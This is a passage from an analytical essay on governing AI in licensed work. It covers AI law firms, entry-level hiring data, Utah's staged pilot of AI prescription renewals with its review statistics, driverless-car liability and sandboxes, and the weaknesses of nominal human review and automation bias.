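In the United States, the tenant's chatbot may face another obstacle, because most states forbid practising law without a licence. Definitions of legal practice vary. Explaining eviction law in general is usually allowed, but telling a particular tenant which defence to use may count as unauthorised practice, even if the advice is correct.

Critics say that such rules protect lawyers' incomes, and economic research gives them some support. In a 2013 study, Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger found that licensed US workers earned about 18 percent more than comparable unlicensed workers, though part of that gap may reflect skill that the survey didn't measure. North Carolina's dental board is a clearer example. The board, most of whose members were practising dentists, ordered non-dentists to stop offering cheap teeth whitening. The US Supreme Court observed in 2015 that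 most of the complaints behind those orders were about the low prices, and few warned of harm to customers.

Professions reply that clients can't judge the work. A client who loses a case seldom knows whether the law or the lawyer was to blame, so she can't rely on switching lawyers after a bad experience. Licensing gives her a lawyer who must keep her secrets, carry insurance and answer to a disciplinary body. Bad legal work also harms opponents and wastes the court's time, though neither chose the lawyer.

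Both sides can be right about the same rule, but a useful test is whether an outsider could satisfy it. An AI company could meet demanding requirements such as insurance, a complaints procedure and audited error rates. A requirement that a lawyer write each letter excludes the company however good its letters are. That requirement is also suspect if lawyers may privately use the same model and charge their usual fee.

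In May 2025, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, a firm whose service comes from an AI litigation assistant. English law lets anyone give ordinary legal advice but reserves a short list of activities, including the conduct of litigation, for authorised people and firms. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. A "polite chaser" letter costs £2, Law Gazette reported. The SRA's chief executive, Paul Philip, argued that the profession should not "pull up the drawbridge" when so many people and small businesses struggle to get legal help.

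Scottish Legal News' *England* explained that named solicitors remain accountable for the firm; the SRA did not license the software itself. Garfield's co-founder, Philip Young, is an experienced commercial litigator. The SRA said the system would not propose case law, which language models are prone to invent. Claimants authorise every automated step, according to MLex's *First purely AI-powered law firm Garfield gets UK regulatory approval* (2025). This stops the software from starting court proceedings on a business's behalf without its knowledge, but the owner is unlikely to notice a legal mistake.

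The Law Society of England and Wales, which represents solicitors, called the authorisation a significant milestone. Its chief executive, Ian Jeffery, accepted that AI firms could make legal services more affordable but insisted on safeguards, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Safeguards essential in era of AI-driven law* (2025). This falls well short of calling for a ban. A cynic could say that the profession has little to lose by being supportive, since few solicitors make a living from chasing £400 invoices and an AI firm still needs solicitors.

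Garfield shows that a licensing system can admit AI while still holding named people responsible. It is much weaker evidence about quality, because the SRA approved the firm's arrangements but did not publish an error rate. Philip's argument is also mainly about the claimant. For a business that would otherwise write off the debt, Garfield may well be better than nothing. But the person who receives the letter now has a claim to answer, and may have neither a lawyer nor a £2 assistant. Legal Futures reported that Garfield planned to move next into small housing disrepair claims, where the cheap help could go to tenants instead.

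### Fewer trainees before AI is ready

A rule that reserves difficult cases for people works only if there are people who can handle them. A trainee caseworker at first takes up more of her senior colleagues' time than she saves, and the office recoups its investment once she can work alone. If the office expects AI to be doing her job by then, it has less reason to hire her now. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment, and they apply the term to workers too, since few people will spend years learning a trade that they expect to disappear. The prediction can then fulfil itself, because an office without experienced staff has to rely on AI.

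A formula from Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, shows how strong the effect can be. They wrote it to study remote work, but it suits expectations about AI as well. In simplified notation, the value of a junior worker to her employer is

*V*ⱼ = (*m* + *λV*ₛ) / (*r* + *λ* + *δ*)

Here *m* is what she contributes in a year after her wage and the cost of supervising her, *V*ₛ is the value of a senior worker, *λ* is the yearly rate at which juniors become senior, *r* is the interest rate and *δ* is the yearly rate at which juniors leave. Suppose she costs the office £10,000 a year more than she contributes, a senior caseworker is worth £100,000 to it, and *λ* is 0.25, *r* is 0.05 and *δ* is 0.10. The trainee is then worth £37,500. If the office now expects AI to halve the value of senior caseworkers, her value falls by five-sixths, to £6,250, even though AI hasn't yet done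 any of the work. Once the expected value of a senior caseworker falls below £40,000, hiring a trainee loses money.

This would undermine the division of work in the imaginary benefits office. Its caseworkers err on only 10 percent of exceptional claims because they learned the job on routine ones. If AI takes all the routine claims, new recruits have to start with the fisherman. Should people's error rate on exceptional claims climb to 40 percent, sending those claims to people would no longer prevent any errors. (Experienced staff may also lose their skills while working with AI, which is a separate problem.)

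### What the hiring figures show

The best-known evidence of a fall in entry-level jobs comes from the US payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, the firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. The study sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could do.

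Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the other three groups it grew by about 10 percent. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups. The gap was 15 percent in the data to July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at the firms in the data rose by about 6 percent.

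The details fit the idea that firms are cutting entry-level jobs. Employers hired fewer young people but did not dismiss more of them. The falls in employment were concentrated in occupations where people use Anthropic's chatbot Claude mainly to automate tasks. Where they use it mainly as an aid, employment was flat or rising.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues are right not to claim that AI caused these patterns. When they compare only the most and least exposed occupations, young workers' employment in the most exposed falls 18 percentage points behind. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap to 9 points. Because exposed jobs tend to need degrees, this adjustment may remove part of AI's effect, or the effect of something else that happened to graduates, such as disrupted education during the pandemic. From 2022 to 2024, the gap was only about 2 points, and possibly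 zero, in the American Community Survey, a large national government survey, compared with 13 points in the ADP data.

Remote work is the main rival to AI as an explanation for the fall in junior hiring. It makes beginners harder to supervise and slows their learning, and it spread in much the same office jobs that AI can do. Lambert and Schindler studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Taken separately, exposure to AI and exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of hires. When they put both into the same model, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often statistically indistinguishable from zero.

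The timing also casts doubt on the AI explanation. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. As the title suggests, the two explanations may be connected, since remote work turned routine office tasks into separate digital pieces that software could later handle. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that a gap that opened during the pandemic had closed by November 2022, so the later fall is new. They also repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as they could with ADP data and found that AI exposure still predicted less junior hiring. The results may differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements.

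*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no spike in unemployment among recent US graduates in the summer of 2026, even counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. This is reassuring about graduates' incomes but less so about the supply of skills, because a graduate who wanted to assess benefit claims and now works in a café counts as employed even though she isn't learning to assess claims.

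European results are just as mixed. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports that in Germany, the ifo Institute found a 14 percent fall since 2022 in full-time employment of people aged 20 to 24 in occupations highly exposed to AI. The same article reports that Eurofound, an EU agency, found no disproportionate effect on the young across the 27 member states. Eurofound looked at people up to 29 and grouped occupations by actual use of AI. In France, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3 percent in the most exposed jobs and 7.5 percent in the least exposed, according to *L'IA ne licencie pas (encore) les jeunes* (Bertheau, 2026).

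None of these employment figures show whether a firm has stopped hiring because AI already does the work or because it expects AI to do it soon. Two German surveys come closer to showing this. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) surveyed managers at 1,435 firms, who expected AI to reduce their hiring over the next two years, especially of beginners. Rost and Stephany had predicted that firms would want more experienced staff to supervise the AI, but the managers expected to hire fewer of them too. In an experiment within the survey, managers asked to imagine complex work were less willing to use AI in place of a new junior than those asked to imagine standardised work, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. Beginners may therefore be safer in jobs that require judgement, but many of them would have acquired that judgement by doing standardised work.

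The other survey, *Beliefs about Bots* (Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar, 2025), tested what happens when employers come to expect more automation. It asked German tax advisers how much of their profession's work machines could do, then showed a random selection of them expert estimates. The experts estimated that machines could do 100 percent of tax clerks' work and 62 percent of advisers' work. Advisers who saw these estimates raised their own, but they didn't change their hiring plans or post fewer vacancies, and they planned more training for their staff. This is evidence against anticipatory disinvestment, at least in the short run. But German tax firms have struggled for years to find clerks, and the survey ended in April 2025, so employers with plenty of applicants and newer models might react differently.

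There is some evidence that AI has already reduced the training of beginners, but it is not conclusive, and the evidence that the expectation of AI has done so is weaker. Either way, an institution that plans to keep people for its exceptional cases needs trainees. The imaginary benefits office could have people decide a random 10 percent of its routine claims. At the caseworkers' usual error rate, those 950 claims would produce about 29 more errors a year than if the AI had decided them, and trainees would probably make more. But the office would keep a supply of competent caseworkers and could continue to compare people with AI on the same kind of claim. Senior staff could catch some of the extra errors when they check the trainees' decisions, which they would do anyway as part of the training.

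## Granting authority in stages

Under staged authorisation, a regulator gives an AI system more authority step by step, and each step depends on evidence from the one before. The rule suggested earlier for a benefits office, under which an auditor checks 3,000 refusals before the system may act alone, has a single step. A fuller version for the same office would have eight parts:

1. A bounded function. The system may decide yearly renewals of housing support for wage earners and nothing else.
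2. An entry test. Before it receives a live claim, the system has to do well on old claims that experienced staff have already decided.
3. A period of full review. An official checks every decision before it takes effect.
4. A sampled audit. Decisions now take effect at once, and officials check a share of them afterwards.
5. Conditions for advancing. The rule states how well the system has to do before it moves from full review to audit.
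6. Conditions for withdrawal. The rule also states which results send the system back to full review or end the permission.
7. An expiry date. The permission ends on a fixed day unless somebody decides to renew it.
8. An independent decision-maker. Whoever decides on each step doesn't sell the system, run it or bank the savings.

Suppliers rarely object to limits on what a system does or to a period of review, because both help them find faults early. They have more reason to resist pass marks, a fixed end date and an evaluator they don't control, so a negotiated agreement is most likely to be vague about those terms.

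### Utah's prescription pilot

Doctronic is a health-technology company whose AI system interviews patients by chat. In October 2025 it signed an agreement with Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Division of Professional Licensing that lets the system renew prescriptions a clinician has already written. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes the pilot as the country's first state-approved programme of its kind. It runs in a regulatory sandbox, a time-limited, supervised setting in which a regulator relaxes specific rules so that a company can test a new service.

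The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is the signed version despite its title. The licensing division promised not to enforce the ban on unlicensed practice against the AI's renewals. It relaxed parts of the telehealth law, including the duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. It also promised not to discipline physicians for unprofessional conduct if they serve only as the named prescriber on a renewal and never deal with the patient. Privacy law still applies, and a harmed patient can still sue the company.

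The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that the licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched". That is hard to reconcile with the promise not to discipline the named prescriber.

To renew a prescription, a patient opens a free account, proves her identity through an outside service and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The AI system reads the label and checks it against Surescripts, a network that holds records of filled prescriptions. It then asks what the drug is for, whether it works and what else she takes, and about any side effects, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. If her answers fit the clinical guidelines, it authorises another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. It can't start a new drug or change a dose. When records conflict or the case looks complicated, it has to pass the request to a physician,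 and the patient or the pharmacist can also request a physician. Each renewal cost $4 at launch, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

The signed list has 192 drugs, from vitamin E to rivaroxaban, a blood thinner that can cause dangerous bleeding. Controlled substances and injectables are not on it. The state has since removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and a headache remedy containing the barbiturate butalbital, which leaves 190. (Press accounts give 190 or 191.)

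As an entry test, Doctronic offered its own study of 500 urgent-care consultations. Its treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 percent of cases, and its leading diagnosis matched in 81 percent. This is some evidence of medical knowledge, but the study tested a different skill from the one needed to renew prescriptions. Urgent care mostly concerns new complaints, whereas a renewal depends on what has changed since a doctor last saw the patient.

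The agreement sets out three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every renewal after it reaches the pharmacy. From then on, they review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. The state later tightened the first phase. Each group of medications now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, describes a 10 percent sample directly after the first 250, omitting the 1,000 patients in between.

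The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no passing score. The same state office, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, did better with a sister pilot, where it requires more than 98 percent agreement in the first 250 cases and more than 99 percent in the next 1,000.

Becker's reported in January that Doctronic had malpractice cover holding the AI to a physician's standard, and the office has said in published answers that its agreements require insurance or self-insurance. Yet the company claimed in its terms of service that it could not be liable for malpractice, and it capped each claim at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, a patient would need more than 50 renewals in six months to raise the cap above $200. In May, the office proposed that the company delete the malpractice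 clause and lift the cap for renewals.

### The first five months

The state published results in May 2026. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. The AI declined to renew in the other 28 percent of cases and escalated them. Reviewers agreed with 69 percent of these escalations and thought the rest were too cautious.

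Out of 100 requests, the AI would renew 72, and the reviewer would approve about 65 of those and question the other 7. The AI would escalate the remaining 28, about 9 of them needlessly. The reviewer and the AI would agree on roughly 85 requests. A needless escalation delays a patient and may cause her to miss some doses, while a wrong renewal could put her in hospital, so it is better to start with an overcautious system.

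The state also reports a higher agreement rate of 97 percent, which counts a recommended renewal as appropriate if at least one of two physicians considered it so. The second physician reviewed a case only when the first had questioned the renewal and asked for more information, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A fair second review would include a sample of the renewals that the first physician approved.

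Even 97 percent agreement would miss the sister pilot's mark of 98 percent. Doctronic's system isn't necessarily worse, because the two pilots may count agreement differently and physicians also disagree among themselves. Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, showed the Medical Board slides indicating that reviewers agree with the AI about as often as with one another. This comparison is useful, although two physicians who agree can both be wrong, especially if both rely on the AI's summary of the conversation.

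The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. They may be honest, but their employer needs high agreement to advance, and patients cannot check their judgement. The state has since begun an independent review, according to Fierce Healthcare.

There is less evidence about harm and benefit. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated its disagreements with physicians as carrying no more than minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, which the office considered unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. That order is sensible for safety,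 but it means the state could decide on renewal knowing little about whether patients miss fewer doses.

### The doctors' objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it went live. In April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. They argued that each refill needs a fresh clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for years.

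The state refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). Officials pointed out that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before the launch and that a physician still approved every renewal. They added that the board's role was advisory and that it should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting. The reply is convincing about phase one, but the board's complaint applies mainly to the later phases, when a patient may have taken the pills before any physician reviews the renewal.

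National bodies have raised the same objection. The American College of Physicians wrote in June that it was concerned about any renewal without a physician's review at the time. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objected that human review becomes episodic as the stages advance. At the Utah Medical Board's 18 June meeting (2026), representatives of the Federation of State Medical Boards said that their guidance treats AI as a tool for assisting clinicians and doesn't cover autonomous use. James Sutton, a physician assistant on the board, complained that the discussion had started with how to do this before anyone asked whether it should be done.

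Physicians have a financial reason to dislike a $4 renewal, but one of the objections doesn't depend on their income. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) points out that physicians use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in and check for other problems. Even an AI that makes every renewal correctly could cause a patient to miss the visit at which her doctor would have found a lump. The agreement limits the number of renewals before a patient must see a clinician, which helps if the limit is low.

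After the dispute, the board and the state's AI office set up a joint working group. The federal Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase one. Its first term runs to October 2026, and it can continue after that only if the AI office decides to extend it.

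### Should the system have to see the patient's records?

Surescripts records which drugs a patient collected, but not why she stopped taking one. Her doctor's electronic record may show failing kidneys, a pregnancy or a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder, which matters for someone on antidepressants. It may also show that a specialist told her to stop a drug that still has a valid prescription.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, describes three options for Doctronic's prescription-renewal pilot. Under option A, Doctronic could renew a prescription only if it retrieved the patient's record or the patient accepted a free video appointment with one of its clinicians. Under option B, Doctronic would recommend both and ask patients who declined why. Option C would leave the pilot unchanged. The office recommended option B.

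It gave three main reasons:

- The list already excludes the drugs for which records matter most.
- Patients get refills elsewhere on little information. Busy clinics approve them in batches, telehealth companies renew drugs for people they have never met, and pharmacists in most states, including Utah, may supply an emergency refill from dispensing records alone.
- A looser rule keeps more patients in the pilot and yields data on why records are hard to obtain.

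The weakest claim is the office's statement that the drug list leaves out drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. The list includes metformin and statins, and the office itself cites kidney tests for metformin and liver tests for statins as reasons to want a record. Later in the memorandum, it asks for laboratory results before the system renews certain blood thinners.

The comparison with other channels is fairer, but the office acknowledges that it has limits. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember her. Doctronic renews long-term treatments, for which a patient's history is most informative. An emergency refill from a Utah pharmacist is a temporary measure for a patient who can't reach her prescriber.

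The office also worries that option A would shut out people without a regular doctor, about 22 percent of Utah adults by one estimate, but those people could still take the free video appointment. Option A would exclude only patients who have no retrievable record and also refuse the appointment. Nobody knows how many such patients there are, but the state could have tried option A for three months and counted them.

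The memorandum is more persuasive on particular drugs. For the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, it proposes asking patients about bleeding before every refill, limiting the first supply to 30 days, and requiring a physician's visit at about day 90 and current laboratory results on file. For chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug that can disturb the body's salts, it proposes a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. Setting requirements by drug puts the burden on the patients at risk and spares those who only need allergy tablets. The state's published list of contract changes includes the new threshold for each drug group and the removal of the two drugs, but omits option B and the rules for blood thinners.

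### What 250 clean cases can prove

Suppose physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 250 cases, this chance is 5 percent when *p* is about 1.2 percent, so at 95 percent confidence, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 84. It may well be far lower, but 250 cases are too few to establish that.

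The table gives the chance of a clean run at different true rates. The column for 1,250 cases corresponds to the first two phases of the signed agreement, assuming each patient makes one request.

| True rate of serious harm | No harm in 250 cases | No harm in 1,250 cases | No harm in 3,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 500 | 61% | 8% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 78% | 29% | 5% |
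| 1 in 10,000 | 98% | 88% | 74% |

A system that harms 1 patient in 1,000 would have about a 78 percent chance of completing the first phase without harming anyone. At 100,000 renewals a year, it would harm about 100 people. To rule out a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence, the state would need about 3,000 cases without harm.

These figures overstate how well the review works, because they assume that physicians notice every harmful renewal. If physicians notice only half, and 1 in 1,000 renewals is harmful, the chance that they find none in the first phase rises to 88 percent. Reviewers who get used to approving a good system's output may notice even fewer.

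The figures also hold only if the system stays the same. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, now that physicians have judged many escalations too cautious. That could help patients, but if the company retuned the system after 200 of the 250 cases, only 50 would test the new version, and 50 cases without an error can't rule out an error rate of almost 6 percent. The agreement provides for continuous improvement but does not send a changed system back to an earlier phase. A better rule would restart the count after any change that affects which renewals the AI approves.

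Counting renewals separately for each drug group makes it much more likely that physicians will catch a problem confined to one group. Suppose the system makes a serious error in 1 of every 100 renewals of blood thinners and none elsewhere. If 10 of the first 250 renewals were for blood thinners, the original rule would miss the problem about 90 percent of the time. With 250 renewals in that group alone, the chance of missing it falls to 8 percent. The signed list sorts its drugs into nine classes. If each class counts as a group, physicians would have to review at least 2,250 renewals before all nine advanced.

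Grouping drugs can still hide differences between them. The class that contains blood thinners also includes aspirin, and 250 mostly uneventful aspirin renewals would provide little evidence about rivaroxaban. The state could require a minimum number of renewals for each of the riskier drugs.

After the full-review stage, reviewers check only a sample of renewals. If 10,000 renewals include 10 harmful ones, a random 10 percent sample misses all of them about 35 percent of the time. A 5 percent sample, which the agreement also allows, misses them all about 60 percent of the time. Even a sample that catches one leaves nine harmed patients whose cases no reviewer has seen. Auditing afterwards can estimate how a system performs, but it doesn't protect patients whose renewals fall outside the sample.

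Physicians could find more harmful renewals with the same effort by checking more of the renewals for high-risk drugs. Suppose 8 of the 10 harmful renewals are among the 500 for high-risk drugs. A random sample of 1,000 would contain one harmful renewal on average. If physicians instead reviewed all 500 high-risk renewals and a random 500 of the rest, they would see all 8, though they might fail to recognise some. The random half is still useful because the regulator may be wrong about which drugs are risky.

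### Moving responsibility along with the authority

In Utah a physician's name stays on the prescription even when she hasn't seen it. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead requires a company to answer for how each authorised vehicle drives. A government minister authorises vehicles that meet the Act's safety standard. While the system is driving, the person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for offences such as speeding or running a red light. That person must still insure the car, and must take over if it gives proper warning.

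If the company's cars drive badly, the regulator can order it to correct the fault, fine it, or vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation, but the company doesn't automatically become liable for the driver's offences. Giving the regulator false safety information, or withholding it, is a crime. An earlier law, from 2018, makes the insurer pay an injured victim first and then recover the money from whoever was at fault, so the victim needn't prove a software defect.

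This matches who is in control. A motorist who is allowed to read a book can't fairly be blamed for a missed red light, and only the company can fix the software. The arrangement would suit later phases of a medical pilot better than putting a physician's name on decisions the physician had no part in, although patients may also want a clinician they can call when something goes wrong.

Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but most of it cannot take effect without detailed regulations, and the government has aimed for full implementation in the second half of 2027. No driver can claim the new immunity until the authorisation scheme is running and has approved a vehicle. In June 2025 ministers announced that they would bring forward a separate permit scheme so that companies could pilot driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026. The Act's design is therefore well developed but almost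 untested, and it is unclear how readily a minister would suspend a popular car's authorisation.

### Sandboxes in Europe, and a proposal for new institutions

Utah waives rules so that it can learn from a live service. The European Union's AI Act also provides for sandboxes, but takes a more cautious approach. A company develops and tests its system under a plan agreed with a national authority, which advises it on how to comply with the law and can stop the test if it finds a risk that nobody can reduce. The company remains liable for any damage, but the authority won't fine it under the Act if it follows the plan in good faith. At the end, the authority writes a report that the company can use to help show its product complies. As passed in 2024, the Act required each member state to have at least one sandbox running by August 2026.

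A European sandbox therefore doesn't give an AI system the authority to prescribe, which remains a matter for each country's medical law. The Act has separate rules for testing high-risk systems on the public outside a sandbox. Such a test may last six months, with one extension of up to six more, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Doctronic's later phases would have difficulty meeting that requirement, because a pharmacist can cancel a renewal only until the patient collects it, and nobody can undo a dose she has already taken.

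Both models depend on a public authority with enough experts to judge the evidence. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, argues in "Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance" (2026) that lawmakers concentrate on the content of rules and neglect the institutions that produce and apply them. She proposes registers for the most advanced AI models and for autonomous agents. She also proposes regulatory markets, in which the government sets the results it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. AI companies must buy the services of one of these regulators, which compete on how they achieve the results.

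A register would make withdrawal easier to enforce. If Utah removed a prescribing agent from the register, every pharmacy could check this before filling the agent's prescriptions. Regulatory markets could supply expertise that a small state office lacks, but a private regulator that needs customers has a reason to be lenient. Credit-rating agencies, paid by the banks whose securities they rated, gave high grades to many mortgage investments that failed in 2008. Hadfield argues that the government must supervise the private regulators and revoke the licences of those that fail. The government would then need enough expertise to recognise a failure, so the shortage of expertise would remain a problem.

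### Do applicants capture the sandbox?

Critics suspect that companies end up running the sandboxes meant to test them, and Utah offers some evidence for this. Doctronic wrote the safety protocol that became part of its contract, so a signed state document includes its claim to have built "the world's best artificial intelligence health assistant". The announcement called the partnership groundbreaking and quoted the company's chief executive hoping that other states would follow, although the agreement disclaims any endorsement. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company chose Utah partly because it was friendly to technology. The company has also talked to regulators in other states, so a strict office might lose applicants to other states.

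Admission to a sandbox can also help companies raise money. In a 2020 working paper, Giulio Cornelli and colleagues found that companies raised about 15 percent more capital after entering the UK's sandbox for financial firms. If investors treat admission as a sign of quality, it can work as an endorsement even when the regulator says it isn't one.

But Utah has also acted against the company's interests. It made the first phase much longer, removed two drugs, challenged the malpractice disclaimer and began an independent review. As of March, according to Stanford Law School's summary, no independent evaluation was planned. Most of these changes followed complaints by the Medical Board, pharmacists, academics and campaigners, who could read the agreement because the state had published it. So the Utah record supports a narrower criticism than regulatory capture, which is that the office responds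 to pressure and the main pressure at the design stage came from the applicant.

The remedy is to involve the critics earlier and give one of them some power. The office now shows new proposals to the board's working group and plans to have outside evaluators vet them. This is a clear improvement, but the board still only advises. The office and the licensing division must both sign an agreement, but both belong to the Department of Commerce, which also announced the partnership. They are independent of Doctronic, but they want Utah's experiment to succeed. A stronger design would require the consent of a body outside the department before any system moved from full review to audit.

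### Do stages ever go backwards?

The other common objection is that each stage is hard to reverse and leads to the next, because it creates users, savings and a company that wants the next stage. In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello warns about scope creep, and Doctronic's founders already hope to add injectable drugs once the system has proved safe.

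Utah hasn't yet moved forward, which counts a little against the objection, but California is a better test. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing self-driving cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and offering them to the public. In August 2023 another state agency let Cruise expand its paid driverless service in San Francisco. That October a Cruise car hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and dragged her along the road. Three weeks later the department suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented what happened. It left the permit for testing with a safety driver in place.

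So regulators can go backwards, but California had unusually favourable conditions. There was video of the accident, the victim was plainly hurt and passengers could take another taxi. When a patient has a stroke three months after a bad renewal, her family may never connect the two. (A withdrawal also needs people who can still do the work, which is harder to arrange than a taxi.)

Utah's office can end the Doctronic agreement at any time and for any reason, but this power is awkward to use on a moderate problem because every patient would lose the service at once. The office wrote a more usable rule for its newer pilots, in which AI diagnoses and treats a few simple conditions. A company in these pilots must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and the report triggers an immediate return to full physician review. Doctronic's signed agreement has no such automatic return to full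 review.

Expiry dates help because they require the company to justify continuing, rather than requiring the regulator to justify stopping. But renewal can become routine. Doctronic's agreement allowed one extension of up to 12 months, and the office's current rules allow two, for a total of three years. A short term can also expire before physicians have reviewed enough cases, forcing the regulator to either end a promising trial or extend it without the evidence it was supposed to produce. It would be better to set the length of each phase by number of cases and make any extension depend on published results.

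Numerical triggers need similar care. Suppose auditors check 1,000 renewals a month and the state accepts a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. If two harmful renewals in a month triggered suspension, a system exactly at the accepted rate would have about a 97 percent chance of being suspended within a year. A trigger of four would lower that chance to about 20 percent. But if the true rate jumped to 5 in 1,000, a trigger of four would detect the increase in the first month only about 73 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for a trigger of two.

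The better trigger depends on what it sets off. If it ends the service, the state will want the higher number and will catch some failures late. If it only returns one group of drugs to full review, the state can use the lower number, because after a false alarm the company only has to supply a few weeks of physicians' time and patients still get their renewals.

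## Human review and who answers for the decision

Most of the safeguards in Utah's pilot depend on a physician noticing a bad renewal. If she approves whatever the system recommends, sending a group of drugs back to full review takes up her time without protecting patients. Benefits offices, banks and courts also use human review as a safeguard, and lawmakers often assume that it works as long as a person is present.

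Nominal review is human review that exists on paper but rarely could or does change the outcome. For review to be effective, the reviewer needs four things:

1. Information. She sees the claimant's file and the grounds for the system's result, and ideally she knows something that the system doesn't.
2. Time. She can read the file before the next one arrives.
3. Competence. She could have decided the claim herself, and she knows which claims the system tends to get wrong.
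4. Power. She can overturn the result, and doing so doesn't damage her career.

A reviewer's skill, time and power can't substitute for one another. The official with 200 refusals to review a day may be an excellent caseworker, but she still has only two minutes for each. Power is the easiest of the three to grant on paper and withhold in practice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns against throughput targets that harm reviewers' careers when they override decisions. Under such a target, an official who approves all 200 refusals meets her quota, while a colleague who reopens 30 has to explain the backlog.

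The reviewer also has to receive the right files. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) describes a small experiment in which a score extracted from a language model determined which outputs went to a person. Nobody had validated that score as a measure of confidence in the final answer. If an office used such a score, the fisherman's claim could fail to reach a reviewer, however good the reviewers were.

### Too much trust and too little

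Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there is evidence against it. It can lead someone to follow wrong advice or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. One way to measure it is to record people's own judgements, show them the machine's output, and count how often they switch from a correct answer to a wrong one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes this method for pathologists.

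*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent and 45.5 percent correctly.

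Part of that gap exists because correct suggestions helped the radiologists, so it overstates the harm from wrong ones. But even the very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. A benefits office probably couldn't rely on its caseworkers to do better.

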